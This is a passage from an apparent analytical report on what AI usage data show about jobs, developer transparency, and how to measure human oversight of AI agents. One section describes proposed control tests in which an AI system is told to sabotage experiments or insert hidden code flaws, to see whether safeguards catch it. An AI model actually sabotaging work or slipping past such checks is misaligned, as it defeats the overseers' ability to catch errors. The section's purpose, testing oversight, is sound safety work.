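The half weight builds in an answer to whether augmentation predicts anything about jobs, because it assumes that collaboration threatens them half as much as delegation does. That is a reasonable guess, but the example of the insurer's handlers shows how it could be too low. The measure as a whole has modest support. For every ten points of extra exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034. No such relationship appears for theoretical exposure alone, so usage data add something, even if only agreement with another forecast.

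Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among workers with no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It could easily miss a smaller one, but it would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%.

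It could also miss the kind of change Anthropic's customers described. The survey data classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, which many people looking for their first job don't have. Others stay in education or take different work, so they never count as unemployed. In July, McCrory wrote that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market, with unemployment at 4.2% according to Fortune. His conclusion was therefore compatible with the hiring cuts he helped to document four months later.

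Massenkoff and McCrory measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in occupations exposed to AI. The rate was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. There was no such fall among workers over 25. Young people who weren't hired into these occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other jobs or returned to study. Surveys also often record job changes inaccurately.

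### Do augmented occupations keep their jobs?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, is the closest thing to a test of the augmentation label. It tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, a US payroll company. Employment fell by 6% to 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the Stanford team attributed this mainly to slower hiring and less to departures.

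Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's early usage data to separate occupations in which people mostly automated tasks with Claude from those in which they mostly augmented their work. The losses among young workers were concentrated in the first group. This is the best evidence that the split between automation and augmentation in the usage data is related to employment. But it covers beginners and compares whole occupations, and it doesn't justify using a single headline percentage to forecast what employers will do.

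Problems with the labels also affect the result. Much of the automated use in Anthropic's early data came from programmers pasting error messages back to Claude. Software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, so the "automating" occupations may partly be ones where employers would have cut hiring anyway. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company and excluded technology firms, and the decline among young workers remained. Frank's finding that conditions worsened before ChatGPT is harder to address with these checks. If he is right, something else started the decline, though AI may since have deepened it.

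By contrast, a Danish study found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours when employers encouraged workers to use chatbots. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, then linked their answers to official records. It compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't, and its estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

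Official records avoid most of the problems of asking managers about causes. But the surveys date from late 2023 and late 2024, when people mainly used chatbots and few had agents. A tool that saves 3% of each handler's time would let the insurer do without about a third of one handler, too little to change a hiring plan. The Danish result is therefore consistent with the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about a workplace where agents work six hours for every hour an employee works. An average across all ages could also hide a fall among beginners as large as the one the Stanford team found.

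Massenkoff and McCrory note that in 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no remarkable shift in the mix of US occupations. That counts against a large upheaval, but it is weaker evidence about slower hiring of beginners, because a company that hires fewer junior programmers and more senior ones still has the same number of programmers.

Companies that use AI intensively may even be growing. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) describes an analysis in which employment at heavy adopters rose by around 10% in the first two years. But growing companies have more money to spend on new software, so their growth may explain the adoption rather than result from it. A company can also add 10% to its workforce while hiring fewer people than it would have without AI, like the insurer with 300 claims a day, so headcount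 alone can't show whether AI reduced hiring.

### Why heavy delegators are optimistic

In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. People with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work the survey covered, including pay, job security and meaning. The differences were largest for pay and the ability to find a new job. If automated use is the kind that threatens jobs, these people would be expected to worry the most. They also expected AI to be able to do more of their tasks within a year.

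These answers are forecasts by the people concerned, and nobody yet knows whether they are right. Selection could explain much of the pattern, because people who like AI may both delegate more to it and expect more good from it, without either causing the other. Anthropic found that the results hardly changed when it accounted for how long people had used Claude.ai, which it treated as a rough measure of enthusiasm. That measure is very rough, since some people may have signed up early because an employer required it, and some enthusiasts may have signed up only recently. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't rule out selection.

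People's jobs could matter as much as their attitudes. Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of US employment, and people in computing and mathematical occupations made up about 30%, compared with 4%. Someone who directs a team already delegates as part of the job, and a senior engineer with a strong reputation has less to fear from a tool that writes code. If such people both delegate more and have more secure jobs, delegation would correlate with optimism even if AI were making work less secure for everyone else.

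The survey has some signs of this. Early-career workers said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than other workers did, and they worried most about losing their jobs. Only 10% of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. People usually rate their own prospects above other people's, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it still matches what employers reported. The two expectations are also consistent, because a senior analyst who hands routine queries to Claude may well earn more while the company decides not to hire the junior who would have written them.

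People who delegated more to AI were also more likely to say that it had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic cautioned that people's skills can erode without their noticing.

The survey's most important selection was by how much people used Claude. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, then dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the roughly three weeks from mid-May. The survey would therefore miss anyone who lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude. Graduates who never got a first job could be included only if they used Claude regularly for something else, and they would have found the questions about pay and job security hard to answer.

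## Who publishes usage data, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic decided whom to invite to that survey, which respondents to keep and which results to publish. Companies that sell AI products have similar control over most usage figures, because they also hold the logs, build the classifiers and write the reports. An outsider who doubts a figure usually has to start from whatever the company chose to release.

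### What developers release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published detailed studies of what people do with their products.

| Developer | What it publishes on use | How often | What it leaves out | Available to download | Who does the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Economic Index reports on chat, Cowork, Claude Code and the API | Six reports between February 2025 and June 2026 | API traffic through cloud resellers; business chat plans, at least in the August and November 2025 samples | Totals for groups of conversations | Anthropic staff |
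| OpenAI | Signals for individual plans; Enterprise Signals for organisations | Several releases in 2026 | From the individual series: business plans, Codex, minors and people who opted out of training | Totals by month, topic and country | OpenAI economists, with David Deming of Harvard |
| Microsoft | Three studies of its Copilot chatbots | Separate papers in 2025 and 2026 | Agents, and Copilot's work inside documents and emails | Scores by occupation from one study | Microsoft researchers |

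The API data in the June 2026 report cover only traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic. They leave out customers who buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Banks and hospitals often prefer to buy software through a cloud provider they already use, so the missing customers may include some of the most closely regulated ones. The published data don't show whether these customers review Claude's output more carefully than other businesses do, or automate more.

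Published usage data can also be out of date. In mid-November 2026, the public dashboard for the Economic Index still listed its last update as 26 June, according to Anthropic. Since that update, the company had made auto mode the default in Claude Code and then in most Claude apps, so outsiders could not use the dashboard to see how those changes had affected use.

OpenAI's data are more recent. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), released on 26 October, covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and its licence lets anyone reuse the data with credit. OpenAI presents its business data separately, as Enterprise Signals. The newest analysis, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 2 December, found that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. This measures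 demand but doesn't show whether anyone checks the answers.

The analysts are rarely independent. Three of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, are named on the January 2026 report by Appel and colleagues. This doesn't show that they shaped the findings, but readers can reasonably assume that the company's leaders knew what it was about to publish.

### What a download lets outsiders check

Rijo could report the fall in the share of ChatGPT messages related to work because OpenAI had released the figures for anyone to download. Public data also make it easier to catch outsiders' mistakes, such as the one Jadhav and Danve probably made, because others can compare the result with Anthropic's.

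However, outsiders can download only totals. They can recalculate a percentage, group the five patterns differently or check whether a headline matches the numbers beneath it. They can't read the conversations to check whether the classifier labelled them correctly. Suppose Claude mislabelled 50,000 feedback loops as task iteration in a sample of a million conversations. The figure for augmentation would be five percentage points too high, and nothing in the file would show the error. Only Anthropic can rerun the same conversations with a different classifier to see how much the labels affect the results.

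Developers have a good reason to keep the conversations private, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. But this means outsiders can check a developer's calculations much more easily than the measurements behind them.

### How the Transparency Index scores them

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they had disclosed specific information. Five indicators concern usage data: which distribution channels the company has data for, how much people use the model, what they use it for, where they are, and how long the company keeps their data. Another seven, labeled "impact", cover information such as the products built on the model, the number of users and the largest government contracts.

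| Developer | Model scored | Usage data (out of 5) | Impact (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | – | – |
| Average of all 13 | | 1.2 | 2.0 |

OpenAI scored one point for usage data, for its policy on keeping and deleting data, and none for disclosing how people used o3. That result is out of date, and OpenAI would probably score higher now. The companies chose their models in May 2025, and Wan and colleagues scored them between July and December, before OpenAI launched Signals.

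In 2025, Google, Meta and xAI had not disclosed enough to earn a point for usage data in the Index, so anyone who wanted to test their statements about how people use their models had little data to check them against. A company with a zero may still have published something about use. For example, it can announce how many people use its chatbot each month without describing what they do with it. That figure would be counted under impact, where Google earned two points.

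The averages, equivalent to 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, also overstate how much most developers disclose. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored far above everyone else, and without them the averages fall to about 13% and 18%. Their high scores don't mean that the public knows how people use their models, because a developer can earn a point by admitting that it lacks the data and naming who has it. Both companies disclosed that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models. The rule is fair to honest companies, but a reader could easily misunderstand Writer's score of 100%.

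The impact indicators also have a gap, because the only assessment of consequences they cover is one of the model's *benefits*. A developer could earn all seven points without publishing anything about whether its customers had cut jobs.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall reflects stricter rules, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new, but companies also cooperated less. Of the companies the Stanford team contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was among those that didn't, so the team compiled its disclosures from public sources.

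Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a more recent review of 13 providers, is more encouraging about usage data. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google and Meta among the providers, but not xAI. The review found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information. It rates the others' progress as "Limited" in one table and "Moderate" in another. It concludes that the public has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. It also warns that companies increasingly disclose information in private under voluntary commitments and recent laws. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, so it isn't a complete outsider either.

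### Two audiences to please

A developer that publishes its own usage data has reasons to slant it in two directions. Workers and legislators would like to hear that AI helps people do their jobs. Investors have more to gain if AI can do the jobs itself, because a company will pay more for a product that saves a salary than for one that saves a few minutes. The same figure can please one group and worry the other, as when Anthropic reported that 77% of API use was automated. The figure was useful to Anthropic as a seller of automation, but awkward because the company calls its agents collaborators.

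OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that at least four million people in the US used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. It also presents AI as a way to make starting a business cheaper. Lower costs would help owners, but a business that uses AI as its "first hire" may take longer to hire its first person. OpenAI filed the post under Global Affairs, not Research. On the page for its December 2025 report on enterprise AI, it put a "Contact sales" button next to the link to the paper. Both details suggest that OpenAI expected the research to persuade someone, though they don't show that the numbers are wrong.

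The two incentives conflict, so readers can't correct for them by adjusting every figure in the same direction. Developers have the least reason to publish results that make their products look neither helpful nor powerful, such as how often a product fails at a task or how many customers stop using it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous sources familiar with the matter said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

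One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, the same month that the NBER study of ChatGPT he co-wrote came out. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He now works at METR, where his work includes methods for evaluating AI, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

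OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's summary of the WIRED article adds that the company pointed to its hiring of a chief economist and its research on AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. It also reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had urged OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. Kwon has a point, since a company that may be causing a problem ought to do more than describe it. But if that means holding back bad news until OpenAI has a remedy, the public would wait longest to hear about the problems that are hardest to solve.

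OpenAI has released far more usage data since the dispute than before, and it still credits Cunningham as an author of the Signals data. That would be a good answer to a charge of general secrecy, but the complaint was about negative findings. The titles of OpenAI's 2026 publications have been consistently upbeat. Four anonymous accounts aren't enough to establish how often it held research back. Outsiders also can't use its published research to disprove the accusation, because they have no list of its unpublished papers.

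### Findings that hurt the developer

Developers do publish unflattering results, such as OpenAI's findings on loneliness and suicidal planning among ChatGPT users, and Claude's low success rate in Anthropic's API records. These results please neither workers nor investors, so they are the best evidence that the companies sometimes publish against their own interests.

Other findings that seem unflattering are more ambiguous. Anthropic's figures on its junior hiring are bad news for graduates, but a potential customer could take them as evidence that the agents work. The company published the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in its announcement of the change that the rate helped justify.

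The June 2026 survey falls somewhere in between. Anthropic reported that 38% of respondents who thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year attributed this to AI, or about 4% of all respondents. Anthropic also volunteered that only 12% of the respondents it linked to usage data were women, which is a large bias. Women automated less than men, even in similar occupations, so a more balanced sample might have looked more collaborative.

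### Evidence from outside the developers

Some records of AI use come from outside the companies that build the models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which customers can send requests to hundreds of models from many developers. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that researchers gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has used a browser panel, which records the websites that volunteers visit, and population surveys, which ask a sample of adults whether and how they use AI.

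| Source | Size | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Over 100 trillion tokens; topic labels for about 0.25% of prompts | How use differs between models from competing developers | Mostly developers and enthusiasts who choose between models; only those who opted in have their topics labelled |
| WildChat | About one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 | The full text of what people wrote and received | People who went looking for free access on a site for AI developers |
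| Pew browser panel | 900 US adults, March 2025 | What people do online without having to remember it | Volunteers who accept tracking; little view of phone apps |
| Pew survey | 5,123 US adults, early 2025 | How many people don't use AI at all | Relies on people's memory and on what they consider to be AI |

In OpenRouter's data, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, which anyone can download. Programming came second, at roughly 15–20%. In Anthropic's study of Claude.ai, companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

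Several differences help explain the gap. Open-weight models often have weaker content filters, so people who want adult or violent fiction have a reason to choose them. The OpenRouter category is also broad and includes games, adult content and some creative dialogue. Finally, Aubakirova and colleagues counted tokens, whereas Anthropic counted conversations. A chat program usually sends the whole story so far to the model with every new message, so a long role-play session can use a very large number of tokens.

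Counting tokens affects the figures for programming too. Its share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year, but coding requests routinely include more than 20,000 tokens of input. If ten out of 100 requests were for code, at 20,000 tokens each, and the other 90 used 2,000 each, programming would make up 53% of the tokens but 10% of the requests. A developer needs the token share to plan how many chips to buy, but the request share shows what people mostly ask AI for.

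The labels are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. A Google classifier assigns them from at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and only for customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. A company handling confidential contracts is unlikely to accept that offer. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform "representative" more than once, which is too strong. Businesses that contract directly with Anthropic or OpenAI have little need for OpenRouter, and neither do people who use ChatGPT on their phones. The team came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, and OpenRouter's business depends on customers wanting to switch between models.

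Even so, OpenRouter can compare usage across developers, which no single developer can do. Anthropic's models received over 60% of programming spending on the platform for most of the period, and Google's received around 15%. An xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, handled more traffic than any other reasoning model in the most recent weeks, excluding the time when it was free. This is useful outside evidence because xAI scored zero on usage data.

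WildChat is far smaller than developers' own logs and covers an earlier period, but anyone can read and relabel its conversations, which no developer allows with its logs. People who know that researchers may publish their chats probably leave out some of their most private questions. Others may have joined because they could use ChatGPT without an account, and asked things they wouldn't have asked under their own name.

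Pew's survey and browser panel both include people who have never knowingly opened a chatbot. In the survey, 34% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT. In the browser panel, 58% of participants made at least one Google search in a single month that produced an AI-written summary. Many of them may not have thought of that as using AI, so a survey question could have missed them. Neither method is much help in testing a claim about augmentation, however, because a browsing record shows only that someone visited ChatGPT, not what they did with the answer.

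Surveys are more informative when researchers link them to other records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. This let them test a claim about jobs without help from a developer, although they still had to rely on workers' own accounts of how they used chatbots.

### Models that leave no record with their developer

A developer can see more of how people use its model in its own app than through its API. If a cloud company resells the model, the requests go to that company's systems, and the developer may learn little more than how much the customer bought.

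The developer of an open-weight model may receive no usage data at all. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model with some additional software. A hospital could download Meta's Llama, install it on its own servers and use it to summarise patients' notes. Its main reason for choosing an open model may be to keep those notes in the hospital. Meta would not receive the prompts or the answers, and it could not tell how many of the summaries a doctor had read, even if its licence required a doctor to read them.

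Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data. One download could serve a hospital with 5,000 staff, while an automated test might download the same file every night without anyone using it. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their OpenRouter data is also an imperfect measure of use. Small models were losing share on OpenRouter, but people often run them on their own machines, so their total use may have been growing.

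Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* lists companies' incentives and the scattered use of open models as obstacles to reporting. In its 2026 review, Partnership on AI found that providers who host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. It also found that guidance on reporting for open models is hard to put into practice, which reduces reporting.

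AI use that developers can't see may be increasing. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. Tunguz's later snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put their share at 69.1%, though he cautioned that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. OpenRouter's customers can change models in minutes, so they probably moved to open models sooner than large companies with long contracts. If those companies follow, reports like the Economic Index and Signals will cover a shrinking share of AI use.

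## Reporting that would let outsiders test a claim

Some statements about how people use AI are too vague for any data to contradict. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's reasons, which were that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and that users can interrupt it or stop a task at any point. Anyone can confirm that these controls exist. But a user who starts a task and goes to lunch is still "in control" in this sense, so usage records could never disprove the statement.

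### From slogan to forecast

A typical slogan, "our product augments workers, with humans in control", contains one claim about how people work with the product and another about whether they would stop its mistakes. The table restates each claim as a forecast, with invented thresholds and dates.

| | "Augments workers" | "Humans in control" |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Employees of US companies that pay for the product | Employees whose job includes approving the agent's work |
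| Product | Chat, agents and the API together, including sales through cloud resellers | The agent, on its default settings |
| Measure | Share of hours of use that fall under task iteration, learning or validation | Share of serious planted errors that reviewers catch before the work takes effect |
| Threshold | At least 55% | At least 80%, while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of sound work |
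| Date | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Who checks | A university team that relabels a random sample | An auditor that plants the errors without telling the developer where they are |

A developer could reasonably choose other numbers, as long as it published them before collecting the data. Each row rules out a way to make the results look better than they are. Without the product row, the developer could quote the figure for chat alone. Reviewers could also catch every planted error by rejecting everything if there were no limit on wrongly rejected work.

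The threshold for augmentation should also be higher than the share one would predict from the products' default settings. If the mix of products alone would produce 50%, a threshold of "at least 45%" is too low.

Neither forecast covers jobs. A developer that uses "augments" as a promise about employment needs a third forecast, for example that its customers' hiring of beginners will fall no faster than at similar companies that don't use the product.

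### Why averages need weights

The first forecast combines several products, so the result depends on each product's share of total use. Suppose 45% of chat use and 75% of API use is automated, which is close to what Anthropic found in November 2025. If the API accounts for 20% of all use, the total is (0.8 × 45%) + (0.2 × 75%), or 51%. If the API accounts for 60%, the total is 63%. The 20% and 60% are invented because Anthropic has not published the real shares. Moving from the first case to the second raises overall automation by 12 points, even though the rate within each product stays the same. A developer could therefore truthfully report no increase in any product while its customers automated more of their work.

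The weights also depend on what the developer counts. In another invented example, a company's staff hold 80 chat conversations in a week, each lasting six minutes and using 2,500 tokens. Its software also runs 20 jobs through the API, each lasting 36 minutes and using 90,000 tokens.

| What the report counts | Chat | API | API's share | Automated share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and jobs | 80 | 20 | 20% | 51% |
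| Hours | 8 | 12 | 60% | 63% |
| Tokens | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | 90% | 72% |

All three totals are correct. In the example, each product's automated share is the same whichever unit is used. In practice, automated jobs may well be longer than collaborative ones, and the totals would then differ even more.

Hours are probably the best unit for a claim about people's work, but they need a definition. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. If an agent works for an hour while its user is in a meeting, a report has to specify whether that hour counts as use and whether it is attributed to the person or the agent.

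Developers may not want rivals to know exactly how much traffic each product carries, but rounded shares would be enough. With a gap of 30 points between the products, rounding the API's share of traffic to the nearest ten percentage points would change the total by at most 1.5 points.

### What a usage report would need

A report that tracks a forecast should use the same definitions in every edition. When a developer changes its classifier, it should label at least one sample with both versions and publish both sets of results, as Anthropic did for August 2025 but not for November. If it replaces a measure, it should keep publishing the old one until the forecast falls due. The report should also cover every product, or estimate how much use it leaves out.

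People should check the classifier's labels, and the report should give the error rate for each label instead of one figure for accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 45% of conversations as automated. The true share is:

(reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a classifier labels 45% of conversations as automated, the true share depends on its detection rate (the percentage of automated conversations it recognises) and its false alarm rate (the percentage of other conversations it wrongly labels as automated). With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the true share is (45 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 53%. With rates of 95% and 20%, it is (45 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 33%. Both classifiers would be right about 86% of the time, so a reader who knew only their accuracy could not tell whether most conversations were automated.

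Outsiders also need usage data linked to later outcomes. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a US Senate hearing in July at which Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center, recommended linking companies' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to include each worker's occupation in the wage records they already file. Government statisticians could then see whether companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior analysts, without asking managers to guess the cause. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that researchers would be comparing the same things.

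### Measuring oversight, not presence

Testing the second forecast requires more than a record that a human was present. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the related problem of whether people at AI companies can still supervise research that AI increasingly carries out. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Several of the metrics would also suit an insurer or a hospital.

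In the most direct test, a company instructs an AI system to misbehave in a controlled copy of its working environment, for example by sabotaging an experiment or inserting a hidden flaw in code, and counts how often the company's safeguards catch the attempt. Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as only low to moderate, since the copy has to resemble the real workplace. Because the test covers all the safeguards together, including automated monitors, a company would have to report separately what people caught to support a claim about *human* control.

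An auditor could test how well reviewers check work by planting errors among ordinary items and recording how often reviewers detect them, how long they look, and how often they change the result. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If they catch 400 of 500, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%.

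The time people spend reviewing AI output is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring it with software that uses AI to categorize the activity on researchers' screens. They acknowledge that staff may object to the tracking and that time is an imperfect guide to quality. Review time is most informative when it is too short for someone to have read the output. Expert users of Claude Code get about 3,200 words of output from each prompt, which would take 13 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who approves it after 20 seconds cannot have read it all, though they may have run a good test instead.

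The rate at which people change results is as ambiguous as an approval rate, but another proposed metric helps resolve the ambiguity. The company picks AI outputs at random, records what kind of review each received, and later records how many defects each had and when someone found them. If carefully reviewed work contains as many defects as unreviewed work, the reviews may be achieving little. But people tend to review difficult work more carefully, which would make careful review look less effective than it is. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning the level of review for low-risk work.

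Planting errors costs money, and staff may resent it, but the practice will become more useful as models improve. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. When real errors are rare, a company could go months without learning that its reviewers have stopped looking for them.

Anthropic has argued against rules that require people to approve every action, saying they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Tests with planted errors are compatible with this view, since a user could pass by letting the agent run and interrupting it in time. They would also test Anthropic's claim that this style of supervision works.

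### Levels of autonomy

Other proposals classify the agent instead of testing its supervisor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent but may be unable to take over. Approvers and observers have even less to do.

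These definitions would make marketing language more precise. Feng and colleagues think "copilot" suits the first level, where the agent does nothing substantial until the user calls on it. An agent that edits company records in the background belongs at a higher level. Anthropic's "virtual collaborator", which can complete a project while the user attends to other things, doesn't fit the collaborator level well, because the user and agent communicate constantly at that level.

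Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice developers make separately from its capability. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. A certificate would help a company choose between products, but it would describe the agent's design, not how people use it. If an agent asks for approval and its user always clicks "yes" without reading, the certificate would still list the user as an "approver", even though the user is acting as an observer at best.

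Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, extend the design approach by scoring the code that runs an agent for its potential impact and the oversight built into it. An inspector doesn't need to run the agent or read anyone's conversations, so the method intrudes very little on privacy. But inspecting the code can show only that an approval step exists, not how people use it.

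In a February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic tried to measure autonomy in actual use by having Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 and 7.7. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons, not precise measurements, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated. A forecast could still use such scores, for instance by predicting that autonomy will stay below a given level wherever risk is high.

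A simpler option is the list that Chan and colleagues recommend of what AI systems may do without human approval. If developers published these lists for their products and dated every revision, outsiders would at least know when a default had changed.

### Who could do the checking

Four groups could check a developer's figures, and each would see something different.

| Who checks | What they could examine | What they could establish | Main weakness |
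|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers with protected access | Labels and, where users consent, conversations, on a secure system | Whether the classifier's labels are right | The developer can choose them and withdraw access |
| Auditors | Internal records and test environments | Whether published figures match the records, and whether reviewers catch planted errors | The developer usually pays them |
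| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand, from several companies | How developers compare on the same measure | They may be slow, and may have to keep the answers secret |
| Users who donate their data | Full conversations and, if they agree, what they did next | Whether people edited or verified the output | Volunteers differ from other users |

The study of ChatGPT messages set a precedent for protected access by using a data clean room. The same arrangement could let researchers rerun a developer's classifier or try their own without removing any conversations. To study the checking that people do outside the chat window, researchers would need donated data. For example, with a worker's permission, they could compare Claude's draft with the report the worker sent.

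Every method sacrifices some privacy. Donated chats often contain other people's secrets, such as a colleague's illness, and those people haven't consented. Linking usage to employment records is riskier, because an employer could use the combined file to see which employees were delegating most of their job to AI. Releasing only totals reduces the danger but hides small companies and rare uses.

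Some measures would reveal fewer trade secrets than others. Chan and colleagues rate surveys of staff views as low in sensitivity. They rate data on defects as moderate to high, because it could reveal poor oversight. Data on AI's part in a company's most important decisions rates high, because it could reveal the company's strategy. They suggest that companies report some sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can't use those totals to test one company's statement, but an auditor could publish whether the company met its forecast and keep the underlying records private.

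Developers could fairly object that a company that publishes its failures will look worse than a rival that measures nothing. This is a reason to require the same report from all large developers. They could also object that staff will learn to game any fixed measure, for example by leaving a document open to increase their recorded reading time. This is a reason to use several measures together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, and to keep the planted errors secret.

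### European rules on oversight

Among current laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring effective oversight. Its *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some uses in education and medicine. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

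Whether Article 14 would reveal a gap depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, but an experiment could show whether anyone presses it in time. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for detailed standards, in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

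The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act does too little to address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness may not help much, since programmers who knew of security incidents were more likely than others to approve agents' actions without close review.

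Developers of high-risk systems must also collect data on how their products perform after release. A regulator could learn from these data that real use differs from intended use, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish them. The high-risk rules may not cover most of the products in this comparison, because the classification depends largely on what the developer intends the system for. A company that describes its chatbot as a general assistant has probably not built a high-risk system, even if some managers use it to rank job applicants. In some cases the employer then takes on the legal duties.

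The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. The European Commission presents it as a way to comply with the AI Act. Outsiders would learn little from it about augmentation or everyday oversight, because it mainly concerns how developers document their models and manage the most serious risks.

### American laws on frontier models

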